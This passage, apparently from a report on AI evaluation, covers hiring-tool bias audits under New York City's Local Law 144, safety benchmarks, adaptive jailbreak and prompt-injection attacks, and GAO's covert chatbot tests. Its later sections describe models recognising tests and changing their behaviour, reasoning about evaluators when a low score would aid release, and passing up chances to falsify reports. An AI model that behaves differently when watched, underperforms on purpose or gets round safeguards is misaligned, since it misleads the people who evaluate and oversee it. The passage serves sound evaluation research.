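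An employer who uses such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. If the tool picks candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of applicants in that group who advance. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

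Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it might be violating other laws against discrimination. Most readers of an audit apply the four-fifths rule, a convention of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces civil rights law in the workplace. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage, though the agency calls it a rule of thumb.

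### What one more selection can do

Suppose a hiring tool selects 100 of 500 applicants in one group and 9 of 60 in another. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths mark. If the tool had selected one more person from the smaller group, the ratio would have been 0.83.

The Wilson interval used earlier applies to a single rate, so a ratio needs its own formula. With *a* of *m* people selected in one group and *b* of *n* in the other, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

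√(1/*a* − 1/*m* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*).

The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is 0.32 here, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio from about 0.40 to 1.40. The tool may select the smaller group at less than half the larger group's rate, or at a considerably higher rate than the larger group. To show that a true ratio of 0.75 is below 0.8, the auditor would need about 95 times as many applicants in each group.

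The four-fifths rule makes many mistakes in small samples. If the tool gave everyone a 20% chance, and the larger group's rate came out at exactly 20%, the smaller group's rate would still fall below four-fifths of that about 21% of the time. If the tool gave members of the smaller group only a 14% chance, a true ratio of 0.70, the group would still reach the four-fifths threshold about 33% of the time.

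Dividing by the highest rate can also mislead, because a small group may have that rate by chance, and every other group is then compared with it. If five of 15 applicants in a third group were selected, its rate would be 33%, and the ratio for the group of 500 would drop from 1 to 0.60 even though the tool treated its members no differently.

Auditors do not always follow this definition. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the published audits, covers 116 audits from 44 reports. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. The auditors had usually disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

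In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with an earlier count of 13 reports, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Those reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so the remaining 4% averages more than one low ratio per report. With so many comparisons, some ratios will fall below 0.8 by chance, especially for small groups. One low ratio is a reason to look more closely at a tool, and a table with most ratios above 0.8 is weak evidence of equal treatment.

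### Groups too small to report

Splitting applicants by sex and by the seven racial and ethnic categories in the audits produces 14 combined groups. Comparing these groups can reveal disparities that separate comparisons by sex and race miss. Suppose a tool selects 30% of white men and Black women but 10% of white women and Black men, and the four groups are the same size. The selection rate is then 20% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, so every ratio by sex or race alone is 1. The ratio of the lowest to the highest rate among the combined groups is 0.33.

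The law lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In practice, this often excludes Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. A percentage is a strange criterion because the precision of a rate depends on the number of people in the group. An auditor with 10,000 applicants may leave out a group of 199, while one with 560 applicants must report on a group of 12. A minimum number of applicants per group, with a confidence interval for every ratio, would work better.

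### Missing and guessed group data

To calculate any of these ratios, the auditor has to know each applicant's group, which many applicants don't disclose. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to state how many people they excluded for this reason, but not how the tool treated them.

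Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants with no recorded group could change each result. If there are *x* such applicants, they might all belong to the group in question, and the tool might have selected all or none of them. If the tool selected *s* of the group's *n* known members, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). The table applies this to the nine selected out of 60 and keeps the larger group's rate at 20%.

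| What the auditor knows | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Every applicant's group | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 further applicants have no recorded group | 0.28 | 3.41 |
| The same, and the tool selected 18 of those 100 | 0.32 | 1.73 |

The last row shows why Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish selection rates for people whose group is unknown. Publishing these rates takes almost no extra work, since the employer already has the figures, and it rules out many of the possibilities.

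Across the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants came from one group. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%. Neither assumption is known to be right, because people who expect discrimination may be more reluctant to state their race.

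An employer might fill the gaps by guessing race from names or addresses, but wrong guesses mix the groups together and so tend to hide differences between them. Suppose a tool selects 20% of 900 majority applicants and 10% of 100 minority applicants, a ratio of 0.50. If the guesses are wrong for one in five people in each group, 260 people will be labelled as minority applicants, 180 of them wrongly. The selection rates will appear to be 19.7% and 16.9%, a ratio of 0.86, so the tool will seem to pass even though it selects minority applicants at half the majority rate.

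### The choice of cutoff

Many hiring tools score each candidate and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median score of all candidates. But an employer with 20 candidates for every job is unlikely to interview half of them.

*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the median can miss. In one of its examples, both groups have an average score of 50, but one group's scores are bunched together (a standard deviation of 6) and the other's are spread out (14). If both distributions are bell-shaped, the results at three cutoffs are as follows.

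| Cutoff | Bunched group above it | Spread-out group above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 76% | 0.80 |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 5% | 24% | 0.20 |

The official ratio is 1, which indicates parity, but an employer who interviews only candidates scoring above 60 will choose members of the group with more widely spread scores five times as often as members of the other group. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores, which would also have missed this disparity.

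The problem also appeared in data from a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates with ten models and used a fixed cutoff of 50 out of 100. Filippi and colleagues made 20 comparisons, checking each model's results by sex and by ethnicity. In four of them, using the median instead of the company's real cutoff changed which side of the four-fifths mark at least one group fell on, and in three of those four only the real cutoff revealed a disparity. The data come from one company, but the result is notable because the company's cutoff was in the middle of the scale, where the two methods should have agreed most often.

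Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible cutoff, then reporting the average and the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. They work for Holistic AI, a company that sells audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. Calculating the ratio at every cutoff would help a vendor whose customers choose different ones. An individual employer just needs the ratio at the cutoff it uses, since an average over all cutoffs includes many that nobody would choose.

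Police face recognition shows the same effect, and its mistakes can lead to someone being stopped or investigated. The software scores how closely two faces resemble each other and reports a possible match if the score reaches a set threshold. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published tests of the live system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At a threshold of 0.60, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups in the rate of false matches. At lower thresholds, the system wrongly matched Black people more often than white or Asian people. False matches are rare at 0.60, so a test can easily miss a difference there, which makes the lack of a significant difference weaker evidence of equality than it sounds.

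The laboratory also tested a separate program that searches the photographs in the Police National Database. It measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned a candidate. At a low setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, rising to 9.9% for Black women.

Raising the threshold reduces such gaps, but the police also lose correct matches. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025 that police leaders had raised it because of the bias and then reversed the decision after forces complained. The higher setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. A certificate that face recognition software is fair is therefore of little use unless it states the threshold, and it no longer applies once somebody changes the setting. The same is true of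 the skin-cancer classifier, whose sensitivity in each group was measured at a single decision cutoff.

### Whose data the auditor uses

Even if a ratio is calculated at the right cutoff, the data may describe the wrong applicants. Local Law 144 distinguishes "historical data", which employers collected while using the tool, from "test data", which is all other data (not a test set in the machine learning sense). Auditors may use test data if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. Of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and they could not tell which the other 9% used.

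Some auditors who used test data generated the applicants' scores at random. If every group's scores come from the same random-number generator, the ratios will be close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for all groups.

Historical data has a different weakness. The law lets auditors pool records from many employers and many kinds of job, which can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose one employer uses a tool to select 40 of 200 men and 20 of 200 women, a ratio of selection rates of 0.50. Other employers use the same tool to select 360 of 1,800 men and 360 of 1,800 women. The pooled ratio is 0.95, and the first employer can post that result as its own audit.

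Readers usually can't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to contain results from the same analyses. Such repetition is legal because employers can pool their data, but a JetBlue applicant learns little about JetBlue from the audit. Also, 62% of the audits did not identify the job the tool was used for.

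Companies have nevertheless drawn sweeping conclusions from these documents. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of any bias, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when race or sex data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no case in which it had failed a tool.

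### Employers who publish nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers during the law's first months and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until late 2024 and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software.

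Outsiders can't tell from these figures how many employers break the law. Tracking software doesn't necessarily score anyone, and each employer decides for itself whether it relies on its tool heavily enough for the law to apply. Two companies can therefore use the same program when only the one that relies on it more needs an audit. An employer that hasn't posted a report may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may have kept its audit private. *Null Compliance* uses its title as the name for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers who comply but not those who don't.

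The same discretion makes the published ratios look better than the full set would. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a bad result therefore has a financial reason not to publish it, so averages from the published audits are not sound estimates for hiring tools in general.

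In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The responsible city department had identified one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential violations in the same material. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

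The 17 violations are only potential ones. They concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, a company that sells bias audits. The 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published something, so the review could not detect employers that should have published but hadn't.

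The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to see any because so few complaints got through. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to study why complaints were so rare or to investigate all the potential violations. It has since gained staff, money and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

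The EEOC plans to rescind the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported a timetable with a final decision in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The underlying statute would remain, so applicants could still sue over a selection method that disadvantages their group without good reason.

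Two related proposals could matter more for measurement. One would end the duty to keep records that allow selection methods to be analysed by race, sex and ethnicity. The other would end the annual workforce report whose racial and ethnic categories Local Law 144 uses. The commissioners voted 2–1 to publish the second proposal, but the law firm Seyfarth notes that the vote did not itself change employers' duties. If both proposals took effect and employers kept less information, auditors would have even more applicants whose group is unknown.

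### When the right answers are biased

Audits under Local Law 144 measure how often a tool selects people from each group, but not whether it selects the right ones. A tool that selected people at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large pool. Comparing error rates would be more informative, and it would avoid the conflict, explained earlier, between equal selection rates and unequal base rates. But it requires knowing how well each applicant would do the job, and employers never find that out for the people they reject.

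Where such answers exist, they may be biased. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known example, a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. An audit that checked these predictions against actual costs would have found little wrong. But less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients who had the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

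The skin-cancer classifier could have a similar fault. Its labels come from biopsies, and doctors may be slower to order one for a suspicious lesion on darker skin. Suppose five melanomas in darker skin had never been biopsied and were counted as benign, and the classifier had flagged one of the five. Its true sensitivity in this group would be 37 out of 45, or 82.2%, instead of 90.0%. Pathologists could not find the error by checking the existing samples, because these five lesions were never sampled. The manufacturer would have to follow patients whose lesions were labeled benign for a year or two and see who was later diagnosed with melanoma.

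Biased labels can even make a perfect system look unfair. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups commit another crime, but the police record 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second. A tool that identified every reoffender correctly would appear to have a false-positive rate of 8% in the first group and 18% in the second. The second group's rate appears higher only because the police missed more of its reoffenders, so more correct predictions are counted as errors. Adjusting the tool to equalise these rates would make it less accurate.

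COMPAS, the dataset of Florida defendants described earlier, has labels of this kind. Researchers still use it and the Adult census data to demonstrate new fairness methods, mostly because both are public and easy to work with. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that the size of the gap between groups in the Adult data depends on an arbitrary income cutoff of $50,000. If a supplier reports that its method removed bias from either dataset, that shows the software runs, but not whether a hiring tool treats applicants in New York equally in 2026, because the people, the decision and the labels are different.

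### Bias benchmarks for language models

Employers now also use language models to read applications, and a model's supplier may offer a score on a bias benchmark as evidence of fairness. As explained earlier, accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, correlates more closely with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias. Even if such a score measured bias well, it would be of limited use to an employer, who needs to know how the model will handle job applications.

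*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether benchmark results carry over to longer, more realistic tasks. It examined three standard measures of how strongly models associate occupations with men or women, all based on short answers to artificial prompts. It compared these with new, matching measures for bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The standard measures had no significant correlation with the realistic ones. The model that scored as least biased on the standard tests was the least biased in realistic use no more often than a randomly chosen model would be.

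The study covered only gender and occupation, and none of its tasks involved a decision about a real person. A different benchmark might predict results in a different use. But a supplier who relies on a benchmark score should have to show that it predicts results in the intended use, and for hiring it is easier to test the task itself.

An auditor can give the model the same CV twice, changing only the name. Suppose the auditor does this with 1,000 CVs, using a name typical of white applicants once and a name typical of Black applicants once. The model recommends 150 CVs under both names, 50 only under the white name and 20 only under the Black name. The selection rates are 20% and 17%, so the impact ratio is 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold. Yet 70 CVs got different results under the two names. If the names made no difference, a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur less than once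 in a thousand tests.

This test needs no group data from applicants and no labels, and it gives far stronger evidence than the nine selections out of 60. But it can only detect bias triggered by the name. A model that marks people down for having attended a historically Black college would treat both copies of the CV the same, so the auditor would need real applications to detect that bias.

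## Testing for safety

Someone testing a chatbot for safety has less to go on than an auditor who swaps the names on a CV, because the auditor knows which change to make and what a fair result would look like. The chatbot may fail on a request that nobody has thought of, or only after a user has tried many times. A good safety score can therefore mislead even if the labels, scoring and statistics are sound. The benchmark may measure something other than safety, the tester may miss failures that a determined person would find, or the model may recognise the test and behave differently from how it would in use.

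### What safety benchmarks measure

In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general ability. In *Safetywashing*, they combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A safety score that can be predicted from a model's general ability adds little evidence that the model is safe, but a developer could raise such a score by making the model more capable and advertise the increase as progress on safety. The models in the study are now old, so its exact correlations matter little, but an assessor can repeat the check on newer models.

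Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gets more out of test results than a plain score does. It assumes that each model has an ability, θ, and that each item has a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*, which is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The chance that a model passes an item is

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If the item's discrimination, *a*, is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time and a model one unit below it passes 12% of the time. If *a* is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a pass is much weaker evidence of the model's ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that a difficult item in a safety test is one on which even relatively safe models tend to respond unsafely. Software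 finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the whole table of passes and failures.

The largest study of this kind is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published in August 2026. The researchers ran 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying qualities that would explain why some abilities rise and fall together. If all eight benchmarks measured one quality called safety, a single factor should have explained most of the variation between models. It explained 47%, while three factors explained 77%.

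| Factor | Benchmarks | What marks the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Other trained programs |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | A search for fixed phrases |

Refusal strictness is the easiest to interpret. Models score well on HarmBench by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused everything would rank top on HarmBench and bottom on OR-Bench-Hard, and abilities on the two benchmarks were strongly negatively correlated. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, so a model's refusals don't indicate whether its answers are true.

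The other two factors are less certain. As the right-hand column shows, the benchmarks in each of the three groups share a marking method that the other groups don't use. Some of the agreement within a group may therefore come from the marking rather than the models' behaviour. This would fit the finding by Desai and colleagues that scoring methods sometimes predict agreement better than subject matter does. Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, is also oddly grouped with a test of misconceptions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their names for the factors are summaries, not validated constructs, and one of their statistical checks favoured two factors over three.

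The finding that one number is not enough is better supported, and it matters to anyone who averages benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 80% on each of three tests of refusing harmful requests, and correctly answers 90% of the harmless requests in a fourth test, for an average of 82.5%. Its developer then makes it refuse more of everything. The three refusal scores rise to 95%, the score on harmless requests falls to 55%, and the average rises to 85%. Under a contract that required an average of 84%, the first version would fail and the second would pass, even though it turns away almost half of the harmless requests. Separate thresholds for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones would prevent this.

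Item response theory also makes testing cheaper by identifying the most informative items. For three of the benchmarks, about ten items, chosen one at a time based on the model's earlier answers, estimated the full score better than ten random items did, at 1 to 3% of the full test's cost. A developer could run such a test after every software update, but it is too imprecise for close decisions. A fixed 25-item test of refusal strictness was typically off by 4.7 points, compared with 6.2 for random items. A short test also has all the faults of the benchmark it is based on, including any failure to predict behaviour in real use.

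### How strong the tester is

A fixed list of harmful requests doesn't test a model against an attacker who adapts to its replies. Researchers learned early how much this matters from image classifiers, which can give the wrong answer when a picture is changed too slightly for a person to notice. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier still gets right after an attacker has altered each pixel by up to a set amount, often about 3% of the brightness range. The true figure depends on the most damaging alteration possible, but a tester can only try the ones that an attack program finds. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack makes it too high.

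Attack programs usually follow the gradient, which measures how the classifier's output shifts as each pixel changes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine new defences from a leading conference and found that seven worked by hiding the gradient, for instance with randomness or with processing steps that the gradient cannot pass through. The damaging alterations still existed, but standard attacks could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues replaced the obstructing steps with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness, which defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. PixelDefend, one of the seven, had a published robust accuracy of 46% on the CIFAR-10 images, and the new attack cut it to 9%. Adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacked pictures, did not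 rely on hiding the gradient and kept an accuracy of about 47% under attack.

Developers were then expected to try adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences whose developers had tried such attacks, and got past all of them. In the same year, Croce and Hein ran a standard collection of attacks on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

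Defences for language models have repeated this history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training) or prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers in these studies chose which defences to test, so the counts do not give a failure rate for all defences. But there is reason to expect reported figures to be inflated in general, because developers have a paper to publish only if they fail to break their own defence.

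The skin-cancer classifier's manufacturer could run into the same difficulty. Adding random specks and blur to the test photographs would support a claim that the classifier tolerates a dirty lens, but not that it withstands someone who alters a photograph on purpose, perhaps for an insurance claim. Random noise hardly ever produces the worst alteration.

### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested four chatbots in spring 2026 while posing as ordinary users. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced feasible information for planning an attack. Two did so for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. Every time, the safeguards refused requests, removed material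 or suspended an account, but the investigators got around them with commonly known techniques. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

A fixed benchmark can miss such failures. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators began with prompts written in advance, some taken from academic studies. These failed on all four platforms, so a test made up only of the prepared prompts would have recorded four passes. The investigators succeeded by improvising follow-ups based on each chatbot's answers.

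Brinsa also describes a letter in which OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy. By that count, 99% of the responses were acceptable, yet GAO obtained usable information from the conversations. Answers that look harmless individually can be harmful in combination, so a safety test for chatbots should score whole conversations as well as single replies.

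GAO ran one test per platform, which shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are. It did not publish which chatbot did what, and no chatbot faced both scenarios, so nobody can use the results to rank the companies. GAO also points out that the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The companies say that their products have changed since the spring, but only a new test could confirm this.

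Repeated attempts can get past a safeguard even if it scores very well. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. A requirement should therefore specify the attacker that the system must withstand, including their time, skill, money and knowledge of how the safeguards work. The system fails if testers succeed even once within those limits. If they do not succeed, the manufacturer has shown only that these testers could not get past the safeguards in the time they had.

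### How evaluators measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A language model reads everything in a test scenario, including the details that make it look staged. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures models' ability to tell a test from real use. It distinguishes this ability from the tendency to wonder unprompted whether a situation is a test and act on the answer, which is harder to measure.

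To measure how well models can tell tests from real use, researchers showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange was part of a benchmark. On the AUC scale, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company, the newest model did best.

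Counting how often a model answers "test" would have been misleading, because in one experiment models labelled 41% to 60% of real sessions as tests, depending on which company's model had taken part in the session. A set of questions that suited one model could also make another look less aware than it was. Asking a model whether a session is a test gives an approximate upper limit on how often it recognises tests without being prompted, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has been able to check.

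Counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test gives a lower limit on how often it notices, since a model can notice without writing it down. In March 2026, OpenAI traced such remarks through part of the training of o3, a 2025 model. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during training on general abilities, before any safety training. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% on scenarios much like the ones in its training. The trade publication Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found rates of 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both 2026 models.

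The fall from 43% to 16% could mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests or that it wrote less about them. Examining a model's internal activity can help distinguish between these explanations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of a document that Anthropic published about one of its models, reports that the model's internal activity suggested it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed only internal signs of awareness, 0.8% only a written remark and 0.3% both. Reading only the model's written output would therefore have missed about 85% of the turns with clear signs of awareness. All these rates come from different scenarios and definitions, so they do not form a trend.

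### Whether recognition changes behaviour

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, recognising more tests can improve its score even if its behaviour is otherwise unchanged. For example, a model might misbehave in 1% of the scenarios it recognises as tests and in 5% of the others. If it recognises 20% of the scenarios, its measured failure rate will be 4.2%. If it recognises 80%, the rate will be 1.8%. With a limit of 3%, the model would fail in the first case and pass in the second, although it would still misbehave 5% of the time when it thought the situation was real.

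In some experiments, a model's awareness that it was being tested affected how safely it behaved. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes work at Apollo Research in which covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they inserted it. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that changing the internal activity of open models to make them more or less aware of a test also altered their safety behaviour, but not in the same way for every model.

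By contrast, a study by Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers. One possible explanation for the disagreement is that deleting a remark does not delete the recognition behind it. Another is that the studies used different tasks, and a model has more reason to adjust its behaviour in a scenario that tempts it to deceive someone than in an ordinary question. Consistent with this, research by Nayan and colleagues, described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

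The o3 results also count against a simple link between reasoning about evaluation and misaligned behavior. In one scenario, the model fills in a private survey and then has to give a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. During training, it reasoned increasingly about who might be checking, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it had started. In another scenario, a question-and-answer test, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased over training when OpenAI told it that a high score would block its release, but not when a low score would. The model seems to have reasoned about the test mainly when it had a motive to underperform.

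The clearest evidence concerns what a model believes a test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In the tests, an AI agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models looked less safe in the tests than they were in real use. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose for the test.

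Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming an objective did, and the right and wrong objectives moved results in opposite directions. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* gives the experiment's most extreme figures, in which GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings and 18% when told that it was about resisting prompt injection. A likely reason is that a model watching for planted instructions has grounds to ignore a warning it finds in a file.

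In real use, nobody announces an objective, so neither 92% nor 18% is the rate to expect. Both figures also come from a company studying its own models. But the experiment shows that evaluators need to ask more than whether a model detected the test. A model can detect a test and still behave as usual, or infer the wrong purpose and fail at something it does reliably in real use. Evaluators who read the model's reasoning should record which objective it inferred, as well as whether it identified the task as a possible test.

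### Making recognition matter less

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by making them more realistic, with plausible files, ordinary errors and tasks that someone might really want done. The consequences have to seem real too, since a model may misbehave in a simulation because it sees that no one can be harmed. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI reported in December 2026 that each new generation of its models shows more evaluation awareness, so a scenario that seemed real to one generation may look staged to the next. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a detectability score alongside each safety result. A regulator could then treat a good result on an easily recognised test as weaker evidence.

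Developers can also build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a method that uses past conversations with identifying details removed. A new model continues each conversation from some point, and evaluators look at what it does. The requests are therefore real and occur in roughly their natural proportions. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used this method to simulate more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

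That result compares two models, so it does not show that either meets a fixed limit, and the flags are only as reliable as the monitor that raises them. The method also needs a similar product already in use, and it cannot cover requests that users have not yet made. It can also leave clues that a conversation is a test. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in real conversations, the original model's identity still affected how test-like the conversations seemed. However, according to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating*, failing tools and other surprises also make models suspect a test in real use, and in some setups models mentioned tests less often in simulation than in deployment.

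Evaluators can inspect a model's internal states instead of relying on what it writes. One tool is a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to the model's internal activity to separate two kinds of input. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUC above 0.7 at each model's best-performing layer. However, a probe may detect the formal style of test questions instead of the model's recognition that it is being tested. Changing the internal activity gives stronger evidence than only observing it. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what the hidden behaviour was because they had trained the model to have it, an advantage that an evaluator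 of a commercial model does not have.

An outsider who can only send questions and read answers can use a cheaper check, which looks for improbable patterns of answers. Item response theory predicts which items a model of a given ability should pass, so a model that fails easy items and passes hard ones stands out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only in parts of it. The check caught at least 90% of the runs with partial caution, but only 35% of those with caution throughout, which resemble the answers of a strict model. Comparing a model with its own earlier ability estimate caught 84% of the runs with caution throughout.

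The pattern check also flagged 10% of ordinary models. If few models game a test, most flags will be false, as with the contamination detector, so a flag is a reason to investigate a model further, not to fail it. The researchers had only told the models to be cautious, and a model trained to evade the check would be harder to catch.

None of these remedies is enough on its own. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Tests are sometimes inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

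## Who runs the tests and what they may see

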